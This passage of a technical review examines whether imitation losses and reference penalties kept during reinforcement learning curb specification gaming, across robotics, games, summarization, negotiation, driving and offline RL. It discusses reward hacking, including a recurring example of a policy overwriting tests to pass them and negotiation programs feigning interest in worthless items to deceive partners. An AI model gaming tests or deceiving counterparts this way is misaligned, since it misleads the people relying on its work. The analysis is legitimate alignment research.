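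Rajeswaran and colleagues had a good reason to keep using the demonstrations after initialization. In the hammer task, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations of hitting the nail become useful only after RL has taught the hand to pick up the hammer reliably, and a method that uses demonstrations only for initialization has stopped using them by then.

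DAPG needed between 3.3 and 6.1 hours of simulated robot time per task, while RL from scratch needed between 16 and 98 hours, even with a reward carefully designed to guide it through each task. With the simple completion reward that DAPG used, RL from scratch never learned three of the four tasks. These results don't separate the benefit of pretraining from that of the fading term. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022), a later study of robot hands, compares DAPG more directly with ordinary RL after cloning. Both methods achieved high success rates on all the study's tasks, so good initialization may provide most of the benefit on such tasks.

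Rajeswaran and colleagues also looked at how the hand moved, which is unusual in this literature. RL with the designed reward produced strange grips on the hammer and unnatural finger positions, and it performed poorly when the researchers changed an object's mass or size. DAPG's movements looked more human and were more robust to these changes. The researchers attribute the difference to human knowledge that is hard to write into a reward. According to *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which applies DAPG to real hardware, the simulated policies outperformed the demonstrations but kept the same style of movement.

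This is some evidence that demonstrations can convey intentions that the reward leaves out. But it is weak evidence about the effect of a persistent imitation loss, because the policies with the strange grips had neither pretraining nor an imitation term, and they also trained on a different reward. Those policies also weren't clearly gaming the reward, since they did drive in the nail. Whether the strange grip counts as a failure depends on how much the designers cared about it.

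### Comparing where policies go

A cloning loss compares actions only in states that the demonstrators visited. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, instead compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each combination of state and action over a whole episode. Their method, POfD, maximizes reward minus a penalty:

$$\eta(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)$$

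Here η is the expected reward, ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. The 2023 survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* notes that this penalty is compatible with several policy gradient methods, including PPO.

If a policy copies the demonstrators perfectly in every state they visited but spends most of its time in other states, its cloning loss is as low as possible but its occupancy penalty is large. POfD therefore penalizes new behavior more directly, as did the discriminator in Damani and colleagues' coding experiment. However, the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so the penalty is at most 0.69λ even for a policy that doesn't overlap with the demonstrations at all. If an exploit yields over 0.69λ more reward than the demonstrators received,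 a policy that always uses the exploit scores better than a perfect imitator.

Kang and colleagues tested POfD on benchmarks with sparse rewards and reported strong results even with few and imperfect demonstrations. POfD's objective uses demonstrations only in the penalty, so removing the penalty shows how much they contribute in total, but not whether they are needed throughout training.

### Penalties toward a policy learned from people

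The clearest measurement of persistence comes from the video game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded human games and then improved it with RL. Throughout RL, they applied a reference penalty on the KL divergence between its current policy and the one it had learned from people. They also gave AlphaStar extra rewards for following strategies sampled from human games.

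In a simplified version of the training, they added these elements one at a time and measured playing strength in Elo points. RL without human data reached 149, imitation alone reached 936, and RL that started from the imitating policy reached 1,020. Adding the KL penalty raised this to 1,400, and adding the rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1,540. The persistent penalty therefore added 380 points to what a good initialization achieved, which corresponds to winning about 90% of games against the agent trained without the penalty.

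The penalty again helps with exploration. A player who has mastered ground units will at first do worse by building aircraft, and random experiments are extremely unlikely to find the thousands of steps that make aircraft worthwhile. The penalty keeps such human strategies in use long enough for RL to improve them. AlphaStar's main reward was for winning the match, which was also the intended outcome, so there was no gap between proxy and true reward for the penalty to guard against.

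OpenAI's VPT, an agent that learned Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online video, used a similar penalty for similar reasons. Its developers, Baker and colleagues, worried that RL would erase skills such as smelting iron before the agent reached the point where they earn reward. Without the penalty, the agent learned to collect only the few basic items it could already obtain before RL, such as logs and crafting tables. This is evidence that the penalty helped the agent retain skills, and that retaining them improved its exploration.

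*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyzes a method that clones an expert and then runs RL with a KL penalty toward the clone. It proves that doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy. The proof assumes that the expert is already close to optimal for the reward. This assumption fails when the reward has an exploit, because demonstrators who do the task as intended are then far from optimal.

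### The cost of surpassing the demonstrator

Nair et al. and Rajeswaran et al. wanted policies that outperform their demonstrators, so both designed the imitation loss to stop constraining the policy once it surpasses them. The Q-filter removes the loss state by state, while DAPG reduces it on a schedule, assuming that the demonstrated actions are at least as good as the policy's at first but would only bias the gradient later. Both methods are sensible if the reward is correct.

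If the reward is flawed, the Q-filter and DAPG's schedule share a weakness with ReLIFT and HPT, the language model methods that stop imitation on problems the model appears to have solved. In the earlier coding example, with an ordinary imitation loss weighted at 0.4 or more, the optimal policy does not game the tests. A Q-filter with an accurate critic removes this protection. Once the policy overwrites the tests, the critic assigns a higher value to that action than to the demonstrated one, and the filter sets the imitation loss to zero, however large its weight. DAPG's schedule has the same effect without a critic, because the imitation weight fades to zero and this restores the optimum of the sequential pipeline.

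An exploit and a better solution both earn more proxy reward than the demonstrations, and the critic learns only from that reward, so it cannot tell them apart. A filter would need another source of information to do so, such as a person who reviews cases where the policy departs from the demonstrations.

### When the reference is wrong away from the data

A further problem with a penalty toward a cloned policy is that the clone has to supply probabilities in states that no demonstrator visited, where it should be uncertain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* shows that when neural networks are trained in the usual way, the spread of their predicted actions instead becomes narrower away from the demonstrations. The penalty then pulls the policy hard toward little more than a guess.

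To measure the effect, the researchers trained a simulated hand to open a door, starting from 25 demonstrations. The reference policies all had the same average actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in their uncertainty. With standard estimates of a neural network's uncertainty, the trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, success reached nearly 100%. Setting a minimum spread for the neural networks did not solve the problem.

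A reference penalty can therefore leave a policy much worse than the reference itself, and a comparison with a badly calibrated reference would make reference penalties in general look weak. The remedy is a reference that is uncertain away from the demonstrations, which penalizes the policy only lightly there. This allows useful exploration in the door task, but when the reward is flawed it can also allow exploits that no demonstrator used, since these tend to lie away from the demonstrations too.

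### Training without the old data

Later work suggests that robots don't need their old data throughout training. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues introduced warm-start RL (WSRL), which pretrains a policy and a critic on recorded data with an offline algorithm. The pretrained policy then collects a small amount of new experience, and ordinary RL continues from there without the old data. WSRL learned faster and reached higher performance than methods that kept the data.

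Zhou and colleagues concluded that the old data had mostly been preventing a sudden collapse at the start of fine-tuning, when the critic is first applied to states unlike those in its training data. The short warm-up also prevents this collapse. This may also explain why Nair and colleagues' sequential baseline failed even with a pretrained critic, since that critic had never been trained on data from the policy it was evaluating. An imitation loss can therefore appear essential when the real problem is a badly managed transition from pretraining to fine-tuning. But WSRL's benchmarks measure success at the intended task, so they don't show whether discarding the data makes gaming more likely.

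Recent work on robot models that take camera images and written instructions combines imitation and RL either jointly or in stages. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that RL alone was unstable in these large models, so they alternated it with supervised training on demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts, which stabilized learning. However, the reward determines which attempts count as successes, so if the robot found an exploit, the next round of supervised training would teach the robot to imitate it.

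In SimpleVLA-RL, Li and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning followed by RL without a reference penalty. The reward depended only on whether the robot completed the task. In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a robot picking up a can and setting it down next to a pot, but after RL the robot had learned to push the can there instead. Li and colleagues present this as a new strategy that RL discovered. That description is right if only the can's final position matters, but if the designers wanted the robot to lift the can, perhaps because it might be open, pushing it is specification gaming. An imitation loss would discourage pushing in both cases.

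## Keeping to human conventions in dialogue, driving and Diplomacy

The robot and game experiments mostly used rewards that described the task correctly. In summarization, dialogue, driving and the board game Diplomacy, by contrast, reward alone tended to produce behavior that people could not use, such as summaries in broken sentences or cars that swerve around traffic, so researchers kept imitation in training to prevent it. Most of them also measured the intended behavior separately from the reward, which makes their results more relevant to specification gaming. But these tasks favor imitation, because part of the goal was to behave like people, and demonstrations provide examples of that.

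### Summaries that score well and read badly

ROUGE, a standard score for summaries, measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to imitate human summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then continued from that model in two ways. One run maximized ROUGE alone, and the other minimized a weighted sum of the RL loss and the imitation loss:

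$$L=\gamma L_{\text{RL}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{imitation}},\qquad \gamma=0.9984$$

For 100 articles, five people rated each model's summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L (the reward) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Imitation, then RL | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Imitation, then RL plus imitation loss | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

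Both RL runs started from the same model, so this is a direct comparison of joint and sequential training. RL alone raised the reward by 3.6 points and lowered readability by 2.6. With the imitation loss, the reward rose by only 1.4 points, but readability and relevance also rose slightly. A later paper, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), left the RL-only model's scores out of its comparison because the summaries were so hard to read.

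One example is about a racing driver who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The RL-only summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50 and ends in fragments such as "In." and "And." The mixed model's summary scores 44 and is in full sentences, but one mentions 11 races in Bahrain that never took place. Here the imitation loss preserved the form of a human summary but did not make it accurate.

The sequential run had no reference penalty, and the mixed run ended with a lower ROUGE score. Stopping the sequential run's RL early, at the mixed run's score, might therefore have kept its summaries readable. Paulus and colleagues chose γ to correct for the different sizes of the two losses, so the small imitation weight of 0.0016 doesn't show how strongly imitation affected training. On New York Times articles, adding the imitation loss barely lowered the reward, with ROUGE-1 falling from 47.22 to 47.03.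 However, the human ratings covered only the other dataset.

### Negotiators and private codes

When two programs earn reward by communicating with each other, nothing requires them to use English, and their messages tend to move away from human language as training continues. Researchers call this language drift.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each side has private values for the items, and both get zero points if they fail to agree. A model that imitated human negotiators was fluent but compromised too easily. The researchers then trained it with RL against a frozen copy of itself, with one imitation update after every four RL updates. They froze the partner because the language had drifted when both programs were learning.

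The language stayed close to human, with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the messages people wrote, rising only from 5.47 to 5.86. But the gains in negotiation did not carry over to people. RL raised the average score against the frozen copy from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but the score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of those negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Programs trained or designed to maximize their score often just rephrased the same demand every turn, which worked on the frozen copy but made people walk away.

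If the score against the copy is the proxy reward and the score against people is the true reward, this is specification gaming, and the imitation updates did not prevent it. Some programs also learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could "concede" it later, although the people in the training data were generally honest. The imitation updates may have kept the wording human but not the conduct. It is hard to say how much they contributed even to the wording, because Lewis and colleagues compared imitation alone with RL plus imitation and did not test the sequential pipeline, in which RL runs without imitation updates.

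*On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared schedules for combining these two kinds of training. In the main game, a speaker program describes a photograph and a listener program tries to pick it out of ten. In self-play, the two train together and succeed when the listener picks correctly, which they can do as well with a private code as with English. The researchers wanted a listener that understands people, so they separately measured its accuracy on captions that people had written.

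Supervised training on captions followed by self-play did better than the reverse order, possibly for a reason seen in a simpler game with a ten-word vocabulary. In that game, self-play found sensible meanings for words that earlier supervision had not covered. Supervision that came after self-play corrected the words it covered but left the language inconsistent, with different words for the same thing.

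In the photograph game, however, the sequential schedule, supervision followed by self-play, did much worse than schedules that kept returning to supervision. Those schedules differed little from one another. Accuracy on human captions usually fell after a round of self-play, and the next supervised round more than reversed the drop. The alternating schedule also beat supervised training alone on the same captions, so self-play helped as long as supervision kept correcting it. Lowe and colleagues picked each schedule's best checkpoint on held-out captions, so training for too long does not by itself explain the sequential schedule's poor result. But that schedule had no reference penalty, and they caution that the ranking of schedules may differ in other domains.

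An imitation loss can prevent language drift more easily than it can stop a model from overwriting tests. In this game, English can earn about as much reward as a private code, so the reward gap Δ, introduced in the earlier coding example, is close to zero. Even a small imitation weight therefore makes English the better choice.

### Driving among recorded people

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Waymo and Google, used the persistent imitation loss in its simplest form. Its method, BC-SAC, added a weighted log-likelihood of human driving to the RL objective. The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The reward penalized only getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. It had no term for making progress, so the researchers relied on imitation for that and all other driving behavior.

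The table shows their results after training on the 10% of recorded scenes that a classifier rated most dangerous. A failure means colliding or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| RL only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
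| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The RL-only car swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one scene it slowed in an intersection and another car hit it from behind. BC-SAC's steering and acceleration looked much more like the human recordings, and it recovered over half of the missing progress. Lu and colleagues also found that adding a small reward for progress moved the car considerably further with little loss of safety, so designers could fix part of this problem in the reward. When they trained on only the hardest 1% of scenes, with a tenth as many demonstrations, BC-SAC made no more progress than RL alone, about 75%, though its runs varied widely. Because the RL-only car never had an imitation stage, the experiment compares training with and without imitation and doesn't show whether imitation needs to persist.

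Other researchers train driving policies by self-play, in which the same policy controls every vehicle in a simulation. The cars can then settle on conventions that work only among themselves, such as driving much closer together than people would tolerate. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, gave each car a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and added a penalty toward τ, a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving:

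$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o)\big)$$

This is a forward KL on the observations o that the policy itself encounters. Like GRPO's penalty, it pushes the policy to imitate the reference, even in situations that no demonstrator faced.

Cars trained with and without the penalty reached their destinations equally often, about 93% of the time, when driving among copies of themselves on the training scenes. When one car drove among recorded human traffic in new scenes, it collided with another vehicle 27% of the time if trained without the penalty and 15% if trained with it. The reward curves had looked alike during training, so they did not reveal that the unpenalized policy was moving steadily further from the human one.

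But recorded cars can't react, so some of these collisions happen because a recorded car drives into the one being tested. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts at-fault collisions separately in a repeat of the experiment with 20 billion steps of simulated driving. Without the penalty, the car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. When the penalty's reference was a clone trained on 30 minutes of human driving, this fell to 0.7%, and with three hours, to 0.6%. The share of collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23% to 2%. Realism, a score from 0 to 1 for resemblance to recorded traffic, rose from 0.680 to 0.725.

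The penalized cars also earned less reward because they took 64 steps on average to finish a trip, while the unpenalized cars took 38. Reward lost 1% of its value with each step, so at the start of a trip, a reward of 1 was worth about 0.68 if it came after 38 steps and 0.53 if it came after 64. Driving at a human pace therefore reduced reward more than speaking English did in the photograph game. The penalty, which kept the same weight throughout, made the policy drive at that pace despite the lower reward. An imitation term must have this effect to prevent gaming.

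A clone that drove poorly on its own could still help train a good policy. The 30-minute clone completed only 37% of scenes among recorded traffic, but the policy trained with it completed 97%. With a clone of only 10 minutes of driving, however, the total collision rate was higher than for cars trained without the penalty. The penalty also roughly doubled how often cars left the road, from 0.6% to between 1.1% and 1.4%.

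An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Realism scores are a biased test of an imitation term because they measure the resemblance it trains for, so collision rates are better evidence. Both self-play studies compare training with and without the penalty, but neither includes a policy that starts from imitation and then continues training without the penalty.

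### Diplomacy with human-like partners

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe but need one another's help to advance. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must signal and recognize cooperation through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) first trained a program on more than 150,000 human games with supervised learning, then trained it with RL through self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the RL stage made the program stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitate people.

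Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the imitating policy in use while the program planned its moves. Their method for Diplomacy, piKL, maximizes

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

where u is the expected reward given the other players' policies and τ is the imitating policy. It predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and played much better.

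In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues combined imitating models with the kind of search that AlphaZero uses. With a moderate weight on the imitating model, the combination correctly predicted 54.3% of moves by chess players rated 1900 to 1999, compared with 53.2% for imitation alone. Some settings improved prediction and also won over 90% of games against the imitating model. At the lowest weight they tried, accuracy fell to 52.4%. People plan ahead too, so adding some planning to an imitating model can make it more humanlike as well as stronger. These experiments vary this weight only during play, so they don't directly test how to schedule it in training.

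Bakhtin and colleagues added the penalty to self-play training and kept it throughout. They tested the two resulting agents, both called Diplodocus, in games with a varied population of other programs, where an average player would score about 14%. An agent trained without human data scored 13%. One that started from imitation and trained by self-play without a penalty scored 15%, so starting from imitation added little. The Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%.

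This comes close to comparing joint and sequential training, but the agents also used different search methods during play. In a further test, all the agents used the same search and only their training differed. Those trained without a penalty still scored far worse against human-like programs and were far worse at predicting human moves, and their predictions became less accurate as training went on. An intermediate design limited drift without a KL penalty by keeping newly learned policies out of the self-play games, and it scored 20% in the mixed population.

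*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) repeatedly retrains a policy on its own improved play, but always keeps the original cloned policy as the reference so that the final policy doesn't drift away from human conventions. PPO's limit on each update doesn't prevent this drift, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

While planning, Diplodocus assumes that players follow the human policy to varying degrees. Unlike a model under an ordinary reference penalty, it then chooses most of its own moves with only a very small penalty for departing from that policy (λ = 0.0001). Much of the benefit may therefore come from practicing against more realistic opponents, and less from restraining the agent itself.

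Realistic opponents matter because an agent can exploit the flaws of a simulated person, as the negotiation programs did. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent to play as well as possible against the plain imitation policy. That agent scored 18% in the mixed population, and they attribute Diplodocus's advantage partly to its overfitting less to the policy's mistakes.

In a later set of 200 games, one program played against six people who did not know which player it was. The two Diplodocus agents scored 27% and 26% on average, the agent trained against the imitating policy 23%, and the agent without human data 13%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the differences among the first three are uncertain. The agent that started from imitation and continued without a penalty did not take part, so the evidence that keeping the penalty works better than only starting from imitation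 comes solely from games against other programs.

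## Behavior regularization in offline reinforcement learning

In driving and Diplomacy, researchers kept an imitation term so that programs would stay compatible with people. Offline RL uses nearly the same term for a different purpose. An offline algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps and never acts during training, which suits settings such as hospitals, where trying out a half-trained policy would be dangerous. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The records can come from any source, good or bad, which researchers call the behavior policy.

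Ordinary RL algorithms usually fail on offline data unless something keeps the policy close to that data, so a persistent imitation term has its clearest benefit in offline RL. But the term prevents failures caused by misestimating rewards, and a policy can game a reward even when its estimates are correct.

### Why unrecorded actions look too good

Most of these methods train an actor and a critic, as Nair and colleagues did. The critic learns by moving its estimate Q(s,a) toward a target:

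$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')$$

The discount γ is slightly below 1. The reward r and next state s′ come from the dataset, but the next action a′ comes from the current policy. If the dataset contains no action similar to a′ in s′, the critic has to extrapolate.

The resulting errors don't average out, because the actor picks the highest estimate. Suppose 100 unrecorded actions are all worth exactly 1, and the critic's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.25 on average. The actor chooses the action with that estimate, and the target then passes the inflated value back to earlier states.

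*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou et al., 2020) points out that online RL can correct such errors. When the policy tries an overrated action and receives less reward than the critic predicted, the critic lowers its estimate. An offline algorithm doesn't get this correction because it can't try the action.

### Keeping the policy near the data

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put many of the proposed remedies into one framework, BRAC. The actor maximizes

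$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_b(\cdot|s)\big)$$

where π_b is the behavior policy, D is some measure of the distance between two distributions, and α is the penalty's weight. Designers can also subtract the penalty at the next state from the critic's target. The values then include the cost of straying from the data later on, as well as now. If D is the reverse KL divergence, this is a reference penalty whose reference is a clone of the recorded behavior.

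Wu and colleagues compared versions of BRAC on four simulated robots, using data from partly trained policies plus random noise. Many simple versions worked well, and a fixed α did slightly better than one that the algorithm adjusted during training.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the idea further. They took an online algorithm called TD3, rescaled the state features to a common range, and added a cloning term to the actor's objective. The result, TD3+BC, chooses the policy by

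$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\frac1N\sum_i|Q(s_i,a_i)|}$$

Here D is the dataset and N is the number of records. The squared distance is the same cloning loss that Nair and colleagues used for block stacking, and it stays in the objective throughout training. In this formula λ multiplies the value, so a larger λ means less imitation, the opposite of its effect in the earlier coding example.

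Dividing by the average size of Q keeps the balance between the two terms independent of the reward's units. With the default α of 2.5 and an average |Q| of 100, λ is 0.025. Moving the actor's output 0.5 away from a recorded action adds 0.25 to the imitation loss, so the move improves the overall objective only if the critic's estimate for the new action is more than 10 higher. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the difference in Q would grow tenfold and λ would shrink tenfold, so the same action would still be best.

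*SelfBC* (2024) describes two precautions that the critic keeps from TD3. The critic uses the lower of two networks' estimates in its target, and adds a little noise to the next action so that a narrow spike in the estimates has less influence.

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a benchmark on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Its scores on 15 datasets for three simulated robots totaled 979, compared with 595 for behavior cloning alone. On data from a partly trained policy for a one-legged hopper, TD3+BC scored 99.5 and cloning scored 30.0, so the cloning term did not prevent the policy from outperforming the behavior in its data. Without that term, the algorithm reached high scores only on some datasets of random behavior.

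The best weight depends on the task. Fujimoto and Gu found almost no difference between α = 2 and α = 3, but performance declined on some tasks at α = 1 and α = 4. For two-handed robot manipulation, however, *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports better results at α = 0.2, which gives imitation over twelve times its default relative weight.

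TD3+BC is still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches it as a simple and strong baseline, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) applies a modified version in a wind tunnel. Newer methods mostly change the kind of policy. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that outputs a single action minimizes the squared distance to their actions by driving straight into the obstacle. A diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains, can represent both routes.

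A KL penalty is difficult to apply to a diffusion policy because the probability of the policy's final action is hard to compute. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalize the sum of the KL divergences of the individual denoising steps. They prove that this leads to the same optimal policy as penalizing the final action, and they apply the penalty to both actor and critic, as in BRAC. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds the log-likelihood of recorded actions to the actor's objective, the usual form of the imitation loss.

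*Guided Flow Policy* (2025) makes the cloning depend on value, so the policy mostly imitates recorded actions that the critic rates highly. This helps when a dataset mixes good and bad behavior. If the reward is flawed, the method has the same weakness as the Q-filter, because the critic would rate gaming in the dataset highly and the policy would imitate it.

### Lowering the values instead

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, changes the critic and leaves the actor's objective alone. It adds this term to the critic's usual loss:

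$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

Minimizing it lowers the values of actions that the policy prefers and raises the values of recorded actions. The two effects cancel for actions that are equally common under the policy and in the data.

If a policy always takes an action that makes up a share p of the records in a state, CQL with exact estimates lowers the policy's estimated value there by α(1/p − 1), and deductions from later states add to this. The deduction is α for an action with a 50% share, 9α for one with a 10% share, and 99α for one with a 1% share. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this quantity as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of distance, between the learned policy and the behavior policy. CQL and behavior regularization thus both penalize the policy for departing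 from the data.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is no higher than its actual value. The required α shrinks as the dataset grows, because more data reduce estimation error.

### What the guarantees assume

The general principle behind these methods is pessimism, which means assigning low value to whatever the data leave uncertain. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which applies this principle directly by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from every estimate. Suppose one treatment worked for 70% of 10,000 patients and another worked for all 4 patients who received it. With a penalty of 1/√n for n patients, the first scores 0.69 and the second 0.50, so the algorithm picks the first. Online algorithms often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, which would favor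 trying the second treatment to learn more about it.

Pessimism reduces how much the data must cover. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, an algorithm that simply trusts its estimates needs good data on every policy it might choose, since any badly measured one could look best by chance. A pessimistic algorithm needs good data only on the policy it is supposed to match. This condition, single-policy coverage, requires a finite bound on

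$$\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

where d is the occupancy measure of the optimal policy π* and μ is the distribution of the data. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time on a state and action that make up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100. If the data lack that pair altogether, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

These guarantees concern the reward in the dataset. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that offline RL theory promises good performance only if the recorded reward is the true one. If it is a proxy, the critic's total error has two parts:

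$$\hat Q-Q_{\text{true}}=\big(\hat Q-Q_{\text{proxy}}\big)+\big(Q_{\text{proxy}}-Q_{\text{true}}\big)$$

One source of error is the critic's mistaken estimate of how much proxy reward an action will bring, which pessimism guards against. Another is the flaw in the reward itself, which would remain even if the critic were perfect. Gao and colleagues describe the purpose of regularization as preventing the "exploitation" of unfamiliar actions. This exploitation differs from specification gaming because the policy exploits the critic's error and ends up with less proxy reward than the critic predicted, whereas a policy that games its specification does receive the reward.

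In a hypothetical log of 10,000 programming attempts, the programmer worked honestly in 9,500 and passed the tests in 60% of them. In the other 500, the programmer overwrote the tests and always passed. With the same 1/√n penalty, honest work scores 0.59 and overwriting scores 0.96, so a pessimistic algorithm learns to overwrite the tests. Six recorded cases of overwriting would be enough to produce this result. With five or fewer, the algorithm would choose honest work, but only because the uncertainty penalty on overwriting would be too large, and more data of the same kind would shrink that penalty.

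CQL's deduction depends on an action's share of the data, so at a fixed α it does not disappear as the log grows. Overwriting has a 5% share, so the deduction for a policy that always overwrites would be 19α. However, designers who follow the theory can lower α as they collect more data, because they need less protection from estimation errors. Lowering α would also weaken any protection the penalty gave against the flawed reward.

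Pessimism does address reward hacking when the flaw in the reward is due to missing data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers a learned reward model that picks the best of many responses written by a language model. The reward model is accurate on typical responses but unreliable on unusual ones, so the top-scoring response among hundreds is often one whose score is too high. The remedy subtracts a penalty for responses that look unfamiliar to the reward model. An SFT loss can serve as a similar form of pessimism when a model learns from human preferences. Neither remedy would correct a flaw that isn't due to missing data, such as a test that reliably passes overwritten files.

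### Training on deliberately wrong rewards

Li and colleagues found that offline RL can sometimes do well with wrong rewards, although the theory gives no guarantee for them. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; CQL; IQL, which learns values only from recorded actions; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from past data and a target score. The experiments covered 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

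The table gives ATAC's scores on five D4RL datasets, always measured with the true reward. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from many stages of its training, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of partly trained and expert policies.

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
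| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The hopper's true reward is higher when it moves forward and stays upright, so the negated reward punishes both. Yet on the medium data, ATAC did better with each wrong reward than with the true one. The policy it learned with zero reward stayed upright for almost all of an episode's 1,000 steps, while the policy that produced the data fell after 457 on average.

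The explanation is how the recordings end. An episode stops when the hopper falls, and Li and colleagues removed the final step of each fall from the data used with wrong rewards. Falling therefore leads to states outside the data, and a pessimistic algorithm assigns those states very low value. The only way to avoid them is to keep hopping, and in this dataset the longest recordings also have the highest true reward. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. The half-cheetah can't end an episode by falling, and all its recordings last 1,000 steps, so every recorded way of moving "survives". With wrong rewards, its scores were no better than those of cloning, and sometimes clearly worse.

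The robot-arm tasks showed a similar effect. In the door-opening task, cloning succeeded 81% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 100% of the time with the true, zero and random rewards and 95% with the negated one. Li and colleagues had changed the benchmark so that an episode ended on success, which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever, while failed attempts ran out of time. In the original version all episodes have the same length, so the data would generally not favor success in this way.

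CQL was much less robust. On the walker's medium data, its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero reward. However, it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the researchers removed the final steps from that data too, so the wrong reward may not have caused the failure.

### Pessimism as a constraint

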